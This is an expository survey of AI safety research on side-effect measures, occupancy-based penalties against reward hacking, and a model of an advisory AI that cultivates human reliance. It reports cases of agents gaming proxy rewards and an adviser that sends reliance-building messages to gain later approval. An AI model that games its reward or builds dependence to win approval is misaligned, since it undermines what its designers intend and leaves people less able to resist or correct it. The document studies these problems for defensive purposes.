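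Finally, the measure covers only one time step. If an arm pushes one cube that later knocks over another, the score for the second cube can be zero at the moment of the push. Seitzer and colleagues left such indirect effects to future work.

### The 2021 experiments

Seitzer and colleagues tested how well a program could identify the states in which an agent can affect an object at the next step. They used two simulations. In one, the agent slides the object along a line by bumping into it. In the other, the agent is a robot arm that picks up the object and moves it. They scored the program by average precision, the share of flagged states that are correct, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. A perfect detector scores 1.

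| Method | Sliding | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| Causal action influence | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Contact between agent and object | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Entropy (uncertainty of the prediction) | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Attention weights of another network | 0.13 | 0.44 |

The contact heuristic misses states where the arm is close enough to touch the object but hasn't yet. The entropy baseline can't distinguish uncertainty about the robot's effect from any other uncertainty. The arm could affect the object in 45% of the pick-and-place test states, so random guessing would score about 0.45. The attention method did no better.

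These results are strong, but the "correct" answers for the arm came from a rule about how far it can reach in one step, and that rule is sometimes wrong. Detection was less accurate on a harder test set, where the arm moved at random and could affect the object in only 3.3% of states. The network also missed some moments when the arm hovered beside the object without touching it, which is when a warning would be useful.

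The agent reached a 60% success rate at pick-and-place four times faster when it received a bonus for being in states of high influence. Choosing exploratory actions by their predicted effect roughly doubled the speed of learning. Training more often on past episodes with high influence was 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast as the usual way of prioritising experience, which favours states where the agent's value estimates were most wrong. Combining two or all three of these methods made learning 4 to 10 times as fast as using none of them. Even with no task reward, the arm learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes.

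### Uses since 2021

In *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024) later used the same measure to create new training examples. They use low scores to find objects that the robot can't affect, then swap those objects' states between recordings. For example, if the recordings only show a microwave being opened while a cabinet is open, the method produces examples with the cabinet closed. It assumes that objects rarely affect each other.

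In a simulated kitchen with unfamiliar starting arrangements, the method raised the success rate from 7% to 81% for moving a kettle and from 1% to 75% for opening a microwave. It hardly helped with operating a light switch or opening a hinged cabinet, where no method exceeded 1%. Armengol Urpí and colleagues suspect that the recordings didn't show how to do those tasks from the robot's starting position.

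In *CAIMAN*, Yuan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) taught a four-legged robot to push a box to a target by rewarding it for reaching states where it could influence the box. They found that a network trained from scratch predicted the box's movement too poorly to be much help. A simple rule of motion, under which the box moves if the robot is close and walking towards it, worked when combined with a network that learned corrections for friction and collisions. In the tasks with walls, neither the rule nor the network was enough by itself. The policies also worked without further training on a real robot pushing a 5.5 kg box, although external cameras tracked both their positions.

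This evidence supports using learned transition models to estimate divergences, at least for a few objects whose positions are known. It also suggests that building some physics into the model can matter more than the choice of divergence.

### Whether the robot could affect an object and whether it did

The measure has a basic limitation for judging side effects because of how it defines a cause. The "but-for" test counts an action as a cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without that action. Seitzer and colleagues apply this test broadly. Suppose an arm beside a cube moves away without touching it. Moving away counts as a cause of the cube's position because a different action would have moved the cube. Every action available in that state is then a cause. Seitzer and colleagues state that the measure can detect whether the agent had influence in that state, but not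 which individual actions were causes.

The score averages over actions, so it is the same whichever action the agent takes. This is easy to misread. *Causal-Aware Intelligent QoE Optimization for VR Interaction with Adaptive Keyframe Extraction* (2025), which applies the measure to virtual-reality streaming, for example, describes a high score as a greater influence of "the action" on the state.

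In the vase room with two actions, the influence is 0.015 nats whether the robot stands still or squeezes past the vase on route B. The KL divergence from the no-op distinguishes the two, since it is 0 for standing still and 0.084 for route B. The separate terms that are averaged to give the influence don't solve the problem, because standing still is 0.019 nats from the average transition distribution and route B is only 0.012. A robot following the rule that picks exploratory actions by their effect would therefore stand still.

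Seitzer and colleagues considered comparing with a world in which the action didn't happen. They decided against it because it is hard to say what would normally have happened, and because some agents have an influence whatever action they take.

Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, judge particular events by testing whether an observed movement would have been less likely if another object had been absent. In air hockey, this distinguishes a puck that the paddle hit from one that slid past it. In a simulated kitchen, their method misjudged 7% of cases, compared with 20% for the best earlier method they tested. The method needs data on what happens when an object is absent, or a model that predicts it.

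Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAG-WAM*, come closer to a no-op baseline. Their model generates one video of the future with a proposed robot action and another without it, scores how well the task is going in each, and subtracts. An action can therefore gain credit for improving a bad situation or lose it for spoiling a good one. The robot completed 74.2% of tasks on a simulated household benchmark, while the best earlier method in the comparison completed 71.5%. The system also used reinforcement learning and a step that revises weak actions, so this gain doesn't show how much the subtraction contributed. The score measures only progress on the task, so breaking a vase doesn't lower it unless the breakage hinders the task.

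The measure's other limitation is that it was designed for seeking influence, and reversing its sign to make it a penalty would create bad incentives. The robot would lose 0.015 nats of reward at every step while the vase is intact. Once the vase breaks, the robot can no longer affect it and the penalty stops, so the robot would have a reason to smash the vase. A safety system could still check the robot's next action more carefully when its influence on a fragile object is high, but none of these studies tested that.

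### Empowerment

Empowerment, introduced by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005, is an older and closely related measure. It is the maximum mutual information between an agent's actions and a future state, taken over all ways of choosing the actions. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, describes it as the control an agent has over its environment and can also sense.

For a single step, causal action influence can never exceed empowerment, because it uses one fixed way of choosing actions, while empowerment uses the way that gives the highest value. In the two-action vase room, they are nearly equal, at 0.0154 nats for influence and 0.0156 for empowerment. But when only one action in a thousand breaks the vase, influence is 0.008 nats and empowerment is 0.69. Empowerment is therefore better at detecting a rare dangerous option, but it is harder to compute and usually treats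 the environment as a whole, while causal action influence gives each object its own score.

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small test environments for safety problems, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) name empowerment as one possible measure of side effects. They credit Amodei and colleagues with the broader suggestion of penalising an agent's potential to influence its environment, and repeat the warning that minimising empowerment directly would create perverse incentives. If the robot can leave the vase intact, move it or break it, each with certainty, its empowerment is $\log 3$, or 1.10 nats. Breaking the vase reduces that to zero, so an agent that minimised empowerment would break it. Leike and colleagues suggest penalising only the "destructive" part of empowerment, meaning the agent's power to lose information or value in the current state, but leave the details to later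 research.

Maximising empowerment would give the robot a reason to keep the vase whole, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it would also encourage the robot to interfere with its environment. They consider penalising only a loss of empowerment relative to a baseline, and conclude that this would miss some side effects. Suppose the robot breaks the vase while opening a cupboard that contains a bowl, which it can leave, move or break, just as it could the vase. Its empowerment is still 1.10 nats, so there is no penalty. Relative reachability would penalise breaking the vase, because the robot can no longer reach the states in which the vase is intact.

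More recent work measures people's empowerment instead. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much influence a bystander loses when an AI assistant helps somebody else, compared with a reference policy for the assistant. This measure covers harm that doesn't involve broken objects, such as the assistant blocking the bystander's way.

The agent's own empowerment may be more useful for deciding how closely to supervise it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies AI agents by how much they can affect their environment, from observation only to comprehensive impact, and mentions empowerment as one way to measure that ability. A regulator choosing safeguards before deployment needs to know what an agent could do, because it has not yet acted.

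## Limiting reward hacking by comparing the states a policy visits

An occupancy measure describes what a policy actually does over a whole run, whereas causal influence and empowerment measure what an agent could do. Comparing a policy's occupancy measure with that of a trusted policy can help when the reward is wrong and leads to reward hacking, in which the agent scores well on the reward it was given but badly on what the designer wanted. For example, in a traffic simulator where autonomous cars merge with human drivers, the designer wants short commutes but rewards average speed. One autonomous car learned to stop permanently on the on-ramp, which raised the average speed by letting highway traffic flow freely, but the cars stuck behind it never arrived.

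### Proxies that fail once an agent optimises them

The agent receives a proxy reward $\tilde R$ in place of the true reward $R$, which nobody has managed to write down. Any definition of reward hacking needs a criterion for a reasonable proxy, because an agent that does badly after training on the opposite of the true reward hasn't hacked anything. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues tried to define proxies that no agent could hack, and found that only rescaled copies of the true reward qualified.

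Laidlaw and colleagues define $r$-correlated proxies and reward hacking relative to a base policy that people already trust. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Average speed qualifies because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive normally. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An $r$-correlated proxy can be arbitrarily wrong in situations the base policy never reaches, such as a car parked forever on an on-ramp.

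It also covers rewards learned from data. If the mean squared error of a learned reward is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, measured on the base policy's behaviour, then $r$ is at least 0.9.

Keeping the agent's action choices close to the base policy's can fail to prevent reward hacking, as happened in the glucose simulator. In this simulator, an agent controls the insulin given to a simulated diabetes patient. The true reward measures the patient's health risk, and the proxy puts weight on the cost of insulin. One policy gave doses very similar to the base policy's, only slightly smaller on average, yet the patient's typical glucose level ended up far outside the healthy range because each dose affects glucose at later steps, so small shortfalls accumulate. The two policies had very different occupancy measures despite their similar action choices.

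### The bound on true reward

Let $J(\pi,R)$ be the average of $R$ over the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$, $\pi_0$ the base policy, and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ the standard deviation of the proxy under it. Let $G$ be how far $\pi$ raises the average true reward above the base policy's, and $g$ how far it raises the average proxy, each in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. Write $\chi^2$ for the chi-squared divergence of $\mu_\pi$ from $\mu_{\pi_0}$. If $\pi$ never does anything that $\pi_0$ never does, then

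$$G\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Suppose $r=0.8$ and the chi-squared divergence is 1, so the last term is 0.6. A policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations must raise the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If it raises the proxy by only 0.5 standard deviations, the right-hand side is negative and the true reward may fall.

The proof is short. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and call them $\tilde Z$ and $Z$. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, $\tilde Z-rZ$, then has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$. Moving from the base policy to $\pi$ changes its average by

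$$\sum_{s,a}\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_0}}\,(\tilde Z-rZ)\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi-\mu_{\pi_0}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\pi_0}}}.$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the product of the variance, $1-r^2$, and the chi-squared divergence. Rearranging gives the theorem. Chi-squared appears because the correlation is an average over the base policy's behaviour. Where $\mu_{\pi_0}$ is tiny, the proxy can be badly wrong with little effect on $r$, so spending more time there must carry a large penalty.

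The agent can't see the left-hand side of the theorem, so it maximises the right-hand side instead, which amounts to

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\|\mu_{\pi_0})},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

The weight falls slowly as the correlation rises, from 0.995 standard deviations at $r=0.1$ to 0.87 at $r=0.5$ and 0.44 at $r=0.9$. A designer who doesn't know $r$ can set $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which is large enough for any $r$. The right-hand side is zero for the base policy, so a perfect optimiser finds a policy for which it is at least zero, and that policy's true reward is no lower than the base policy's.

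That rules out reward hacking, but it doesn't guarantee improvement. For every $r$ between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct environments in which a policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the bound is never positive.

### Why a penalty on actions gives no such guarantee

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that no penalty on action choices can replace the occupancy term in general. Their counterexample has four states, with $r=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.99$. The agent spends three quarters of its time in two states where the proxy equals the true reward and the agent's choices make no difference. Under the base policy, it splits the rest evenly between a good state, with true reward 1, and a bad state, with true reward −1. The proxy has the wrong sign in both of these states. The base policy moves from the good state to the bad one with probability 1% per step and cannot return.

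A second policy makes that move with probability 2%. Its action choices are never more than 0.01 from the base policy's in total variation, and the KL divergence between them averages 0.0003 nats. But the agent now spends a third less time in the good state, and spends that time in the bad state instead. The proxy rises by 0.083 and the true reward falls by the same amount. A KL penalty on actions would need a weight of about 250 to make this change unattractive. The occupancy penalty at the weight from the theorem is 0.144, which is more than the gain in the proxy, so it does make the change unattractive.

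The result covers every f-divergence between action choices and every increasing function of it, but it assumes the penalty is fixed before the environment, including $\gamma$, is chosen. A designer who knows the horizon could multiply the action penalty by $1/(1-\gamma)$, much as the trust-region bounds do. In this example, that would raise the KL penalty to about 0.03 nats, and it would stay near that level even if $\gamma$ approached 1 and the probabilities of moving shrank in proportion. The result therefore shows only that an action penalty can miss slow drift if it ignores the horizon.

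### Estimating the divergence with a discriminator

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural network that drives cars. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio between two occupancy measures with a discriminator, a second network trained to tell which policy a state and action came from. Its output $d(s,a)$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\pi_0}}\big[\log(1+e^{d})\big],$$

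and the best possible output is $\log(\mu_\pi/\mu_{\pi_0})$. If a situation makes up 2% of the new policy's data and 1% of the base policy's, the output should be $\log 2$. They call the resulting algorithm Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization, or ORPO. It repeats five steps:

1. Run the current policy and the base policy, and record the states and actions.
2. Train the discriminator on the two sets of records.
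3. Average $e^d-1$ over the current policy's records to estimate $\chi^2$.
4. Subtract $\lambda e^{d}/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ from the reward for each recorded state and action.
5. Improve the policy on the adjusted rewards with PPO.

The KL version instead subtracts $\lambda d$ in the fourth step. The difference matters most in unfamiliar situations. If the new policy visits a situation 100 times as often as the base policy does, the KL version subtracts an amount proportional to 4.6, and the chi-squared version subtracts an amount proportional to 100.

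The exponential of a network's output can be very large, so ORPO clips the adjustment to the reward and drops the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating $\chi^2$. This keeps training stable, but it also caps the penalty, infinite in the theorem, for doing something the base policy never does.

### Results in five environments

Besides the traffic and glucose tasks, Laidlaw and colleagues used a pandemic simulator in which the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy reward leaves out political costs. In a small gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered. In the chatbot task, the proxy is a reward model with 70 million parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters stands in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better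 for every task.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Chi-squared, states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
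| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| KL, states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The difference is clearest for glucose, where neither action penalty beat the base policy. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward.

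Results in the other environments were more mixed. In traffic, the chi-squared penalty on states alone did much worse than the one on actions, and barely better than the base policy. One possible reason is that the true reward also depends on how hard the cars accelerate, which is an action, and the theorem holds for states alone only if the rewards don't depend on actions. In the pandemic simulator, the KL penalty on states did best but closed only about a fifth of the gap. In the tomato environment, ORPO beat the agent trained on the true reward, which means the agent trained on the true reward can't have found the best policy.

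Each entry also uses the penalty weight that gave the highest true reward, which a designer wouldn't know. The results across all weights are less favourable. With $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}$, which should be safe whatever the correlation, the state-and-action chi-squared penalty scored −113.3 on glucose, well below the base policy's −72.6. A perfect optimiser with a perfect estimate of the divergence could not have scored below the base policy, so the formula's guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to the algorithm.

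For the chatbot, the choice of weight mattered less with the chi-squared penalty than with the KL penalty. Chatbots trained with chi-squared beat the base policy at every weight tested from 0.0008 to 0.08, while those trained with KL beat it only at 0.025 and 0.08. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare the trained chatbots' replies with the base policy's. With the best chi-squared weight, the five runs won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. With the best KL weight, the median was 51.5%, but one run hacked its reward and won 12%.

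### Reruns with a better discriminator

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) reports that ORPO's discriminator was often hardly learning. In the traffic environment, its loss stayed near 1.4 throughout training. A discriminator that outputs zero everywhere, and so detects no difference between the policies, has a loss of $2\log 2$, or 1.39. Increasing the number of passes through the data from 5 to 200 per iteration brought the loss below 0.2.

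They also worked out the exact worst case over all true rewards with the given correlation. If the proxy gain is $g$ standard deviations, the worst possible change in true reward, also in standard deviations, is

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

This is positive exactly when the earlier bound is, so it certifies the same policies as improvements. But it is tighter. In the four-state example, the earlier bound allows a loss of 0.12, while the exact worst case is 0.083, the loss that actually occurs. Liu and colleagues train policies to maximise this worst case. Their reruns, on a different scale for traffic from the table above, gave these true rewards:

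| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −1,004 | −12.01 | −79.7 | 5.96 |
| ORPO | −666 | −12.84 | −49.7 | 9.10 |
| ORPO, discriminator trained longer | −799 | −11.06 | −48.3 | 7.96 |
| Worst-case method | −750 | −11.01 | −48.2 | 8.24 |

In the pandemic simulator, the original ORPO earned less true reward than the base policy, which is reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. A better discriminator fixed this but lowered the true reward in the traffic and tomato environments. A more accurate estimate of the divergence brings the penalty closer to what the theorem requires, but a more accurate penalty can also block changes that would have turned out well.

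The two sets of tomato results are hard to reconcile. Liu and colleagues ran ORPO with nine weights between 0.021 and 0.050, and every run averaged less than 1, far below the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues had reported 8.6 and 8.0 at weights of 0.025 and 0.05, so something in the implementation must matter a great deal.

There is also no established way to choose $r$. Liu and colleagues pick the value whose policy has the best worst-case return, which at least doesn't require the true reward. They also suggest labelling a sample of the base policy's behaviour with true rewards and computing the correlation. With 100 independent labels and a measured correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 0.63. This interval is wide, but the theorem's weight would fall only from 0.94 to 0.77 standard deviations across it.

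### Measuring from a trusted policy instead of from inaction

The side-effect penalties in SafeLife and the gridworlds mostly ask how the world differs from one in which the agent did nothing. That would be a bad baseline in the traffic simulator, because the hack is to do nothing. A car parked on the on-ramp has no impact compared with a no-op that leaves it there, even though its behaviour is extremely unusual compared with ordinary human driving. An insulin pump is similar, since the no-op is to give no insulin and the proxy already pushes the agent towards giving less.

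The drawback is that a trusted policy's faults become part of the baseline. If human drivers tailgate, a car that tailgates equally often gets no penalty for it, but a car that never tailgates does. The penalty measures how much the agent's behaviour differs from the trusted policy's, so an improvement can raise it as much as a harmful change.

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how much this matters. Suppose the base policy earns a proxy return of 5, the policy the designer wants earns 8 at a divergence of 3, and the hack earns 20 at a divergence of 6. Under the penalised objective, the desired policy scores higher than the base policy only if $\lambda$ is below 1, and higher than the hack only if $\lambda$ is above 4, so no weight makes it score higher than both.

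They checked for such conflicts in four gridworlds, with ten training runs in each. When the policies took a random action 5% of the time, a suitable weight for the chi-squared penalty existed in six, four and three of the ten runs in three of the worlds, and in none in the fourth. In that world, diamonds earn a reward and rocks a penalty, until the agent flips a switch that makes rocks look ten times as valuable as diamonds. The KL penalty did worse overall, with a suitable weight in four, five, zero and zero runs. The test is a little harsh, because it compares only three fixed policies, and training with the penalty might find a fourth that is better than the base policy without being a hack. But it shows that a trusted policy can be too far from good behaviour to be a useful reference point for the penalty.

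Opryshko and colleagues propose judging each new experience instead. Their agent simulates further training with and without the experience, scores the two resulting policies using its current estimate of reward, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. This performed nearly as well as training on the true reward in all four gridworlds and on three simulated robots. The method needs no trusted policy, but its initial data must be free of hacks, because the check won't discard experiences containing a hack the agent has already learned to value.

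### Single replies and multi-step agents

The chatbot column in the first table has only action penalties because action and occupancy penalties are the same for a single reply. The state is the prompt, and the chatbot has no influence on which prompts arrive. The occupancy of a prompt and reply is therefore the prompt's probability times the reply's probability given that prompt. The prompt's probability cancels in the ratio of two policies' occupancies, leaving the ratio of their reply probabilities. Every f-divergence between the occupancy measures therefore equals the same f-divergence between the policies' reply distributions, averaged over prompts.

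Laidlaw and colleagues also consider a chatbot that chooses one token, or piece of a word, at a time. The state is all the text so far, and only one sequence of choices leads to each state. The KL divergence between occupancy measures then equals the discounted sum of the KL divergences between action choices, but the same isn't true of chi-squared divergence.

They expect the two kinds of penalty to differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations. Whether the penalties differ depends on what counts as the state. The proof for tokens assumes a deterministic environment, but the environment's probabilities are the same for both policies and cancel in the ratio. The KL equality therefore still holds if the state is the agent's entire transcript, including everything its tools returned. It fails when the state describes only the world, because many transcripts can leave a computer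 with the same files. By the data-processing inequality, the KL divergence over such states cannot exceed the sum over actions. An occupancy penalty could then ignore harmless differences in how an agent words its commands and apply only when the files end up different.

That is a good argument for occupancy penalties on software agents, but it is still theoretical. Laidlaw et al., Liu et al. and Opryshko et al. ran experiments in simulators and gridworlds, and the first two also tested single-reply chatbots. None tested a language model that acts over several steps.

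Work on language models has mostly kept the KL penalty on actions or tried other remedies. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) steer training towards policies for which the reward model is likely to be accurate. They link this accuracy to how flat the training objective is around the policy. Their method won more comparisons judged by a GPT model and prevented hacking of an AI judge on mathematics tasks. They also found that resetting the reference policy during training leads to flatter regions, where the reward is more accurate. However, resetting it to the current policy has the same weakness as a stepwise baseline, because the penalty no longer counts how far the model has already moved from its original behaviour.

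## An adviser that acts only through a person

A chatbot that can only send text changes nothing until somebody acts on what it wrote. Some AI safety researchers have therefore proposed "boxing" powerful systems, which means letting them answer questions but not affect the world in any other way. The reader can always ignore the answers. In August 2026, Oberman published a mathematical model of this arrangement to find out whether the freedom to ignore advice still protects people after a long relationship with the adviser.

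His everyday example is driving directions. A driver checks the assistant's routes at first, stops checking because they are usually right, and a year later can't find the way alone. The driver's goals haven't changed, and no single direction did any harm.

### Following advice with probability ε

In each round, the person follows the AI's message $m_t$ with probability $\varepsilon_t$, called reliance here, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. If $T_0$ is the transition distribution under the person's default behaviour and $D$ is the one that results from obeying the message, the next state comes from the mixture

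$$x_{t+1}\sim(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(\cdot|x_t)+\varepsilon_t\,D(\cdot|x_t,m_t).$$

Reliance grows with use and fades with disuse:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)(1-\varepsilon_t).$$

Here $\eta(m)$ is how strongly a message $m$ builds reliance. It is high for a flattering or engaging message and can be zero for a plain answer. The factor $(1-\varepsilon_t)$ slows the growth as reliance approaches 1, and $\delta$ is the share of reliance that fades each round. With $\eta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, reliance rises from 0 to 0.10, 0.185 and 0.257 in the first three rounds and settles at $\eta/(\eta+\delta)$, or two thirds. If the adviser then gives only plain answers with $\eta=0$, reliance halves in about 14 rounds.

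### Total variation as a measure of power

Oberman defines the AI's power as the largest total variation it can create between two occupancy measures over states and actions, one with the adviser and one without it:

$$\mathrm{Dev}(x,\varepsilon)=\sup_\sigma\,\mathrm{TV}\big(f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon},\,f_x^{T_0}\big).$$

The supremum is over $\sigma$, the adviser's rule for choosing messages, with $\varepsilon$ fixed. Like empowerment, it measures what the AI could do, regardless of what it actually does.

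The one-step version has a simple form. Let $J_0$ be the joint distribution of the person's action and the next state by default, and $J_m$ the same when the person obeys message $m$. With reliance $\varepsilon$, the joint distribution is $(1-\varepsilon)J_0+\varepsilon J_m$. Subtracting $J_0$ leaves $\varepsilon(J_m-J_0)$, so

$$\mathrm{TV}\big((1-\varepsilon)J_0+\varepsilon J_m,\;J_0\big)=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(J_m,J_0).$$

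The one-step effect is therefore $\varepsilon$ times the effect at full compliance. It can't exceed $\varepsilon$, and it equals $\varepsilon$ whenever the message recommends an action the person would never take by default.

Suppose a person in the vase room would normally stand still, but when advised to take route B, does so half the time. The vase's next-state distribution shifts by only 0.04, but the distance between the joint distributions is 0.5, because the person's action differs from the default half the time.

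Oberman's smallest example has only one state. In each round, a person chooses between A, a hard task worth 1, and B, an easy one worth 0. Alone, they always choose A, but the adviser recommends B. The next state is the same whatever the person does, so comparing next states gives a distance of zero even at $\varepsilon=1$, when the adviser determines every action. The distance between the joint distributions of action and next state is $\varepsilon$, which is also the share of value the person loses. Comparing next states would also give $\varepsilon$ if the state included the last action.

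Over many rounds, the AI's power can be much larger than $\varepsilon$. In another of his examples, a good state lasts until the person follows bad advice, which leads to a permanent bad state. With $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\gamma=0.9$, an adviser that always gives bad advice moves 31% of the discounted occupancy to the bad state.

Oberman measures the person's power differently, by the value they can guarantee whatever the adviser writes. His form of the simulation lemma shows that this is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ below what they could achieve alone. In the A-or-B example, they can guarantee $1-\varepsilon$ per round. The guarantee is lower even with a helpful adviser that always recommends A. The person then loses nothing in practice, but couldn't fully resist if the adviser began to recommend B. Oberman takes this view of power from republican political philosophy, in which people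 are unfree if somebody could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does.

### When it pays to build reliance

Suppose the AI's reward is the person's approval in each round. A plain answer earns full approval, and a message that builds reliance earns $c$ less because it is slightly less useful. Suppose also that the person gives extra approval of $\alpha\varepsilon$, because someone who already defers to the adviser questions it less.

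Building reliance is then an investment. If reliance doesn't fade, another such message pays for itself when

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\alpha\,\eta\,(1-\varepsilon)>c.$$

The left side is the extra approval in all later rounds, discounted to the present. The table shows one reliance path, with $\alpha=1$, $c=\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.55$.

| Message | Reliance before | Reliance after | Later approval gained | Approval lost now |
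|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.1 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.110 | 0.1 |
| Third | 0.19 | 0.271 | 0.099 | 0.1 |

The third message isn't worth sending, so the best policy is to send two and then give plain answers forever, which keeps reliance at 0.19. If $\gamma$ is 0.45, even the first message gains only 0.082, so the adviser sends no such messages. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, it sends 21 of them and reliance reaches 0.89. All three cases have the same reward function and differ only in $\gamma$, the weight on the future.

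The length of the relationship matters in the same way. Oberman sets $\eta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.95$, and resets reliance to zero at the end of each session. In a 15-round session, the first message can add approval in 14 later rounds, for a discounted gain of 0.097, which is less than the 0.1 lost by sending it. In a 16-round session, the gain is 0.102, so sending the message is worthwhile.

This is a sharp change in the best policy, but at first it barely affects the person. The same calculation for other lengths gives the following results.

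| Rounds in a session | Messages that build reliance | Highest reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| No limit | 64 | 0.47 |

The threshold also depends heavily on the cost $c$. It falls between 6 and 7 rounds when $c$ is 0.05, but when $c$ is 0.2, building reliance is never worthwhile, however many rounds there are. So the figure of 15 rounds is an illustration, not a recommended limit for real chatbots.

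When reliance fades, the exact stopping point has no known formula. Oberman computed it for four sets of parameters. In one set ($\eta=0.1$, $\delta=0.05$, $\gamma=0.9$), the adviser never stops building reliance, because it has to replace what fades.

### Checks at deployment, caps and resets

Suppose a safety team certifies that reliance is low at deployment, and afterwards accepts any message whose one-step effect is no larger than the current reliance $\varepsilon$. Every message passes, because the one-step effect can never exceed $\varepsilon$, but reliance can still grow. With $\alpha=1$, $c=\eta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it rises from zero to 0.99, at which point the person can guarantee only 1% of the original value per round. Oberman proves that the only limit based on the starting level alone that works for every discount factor is the trivial one, which allows everything to be lost.

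Part of this result comes from how he defines the check, since a test against current reliance could never fail. A team that compared each message's influence with a fixed limit would at least object once the adviser exceeded it. But the team would still miss growing reliance, because a message can recommend exactly what the person was about to do, and so have no measured effect, while making them more likely to follow the next one.

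A cap is a limit on $\varepsilon$ that the conversation can't change. If reliance never exceeds $\bar\varepsilon$, the person can always guarantee a value within $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ of what they could achieve alone from their current state. This guarantee doesn't cover losses that have already happened. In the example with a permanent bad state, a cap of 0.05 still leaves a 99.4% chance that the person is in the bad state after 100 rounds. Measured from the start with $\gamma=0.9$, the loss is only 3.1 out of 10, as in Lobel and Parr's example, but measured from round 100, almost all the value is gone. The adviser also still has a reason to build reliance up to the cap, unless the cap is lower than what a single message adds.

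A reset returns reliance to a low level at regular intervals. If sessions are short enough, this removes the incentive to build reliance, as in the 15-round case. But resets don't limit what an adviser with some other motive could do within a session. If each message could close 10% of the remaining gap to full reliance, 14 messages would bring reliance to 0.77 within one 15-round session. Resets also don't undo harm from earlier sessions.

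It is also unclear how to carry out a reset. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but clearing the AI's memory doesn't clear the person's habits. There is some evidence that this matters. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots received summaries of earlier conversations, some received a summary of a survey, and some retained nothing. People's willingness to take the advice rose in all three groups, by about 0.08 standard deviations per session, and not significantly faster when the chatbot had a memory. The growth was small, but it occurred even when the chatbot retained nothing. The theorem does allow reliance to return to a level above zero, but the influence possible within a session is then higher.

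### The assumptions

These results are theorems about a model, and Oberman calls the reliance rule "deliberately a caricature". The work involved no human participants, and he chose the parameters for illustration.

One assumption is that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do. Without this assumption, the adviser can become weaker as the person relies on it more. For example, an AI that can only write "do B" but gets approval when the person does A would prefer that the person ignore it. Oberman considers the assumption realistic for a language model, which can write any text up to some length. This is probably the safest assumption in the model, and the upper limits on the person's loss don't depend on it.

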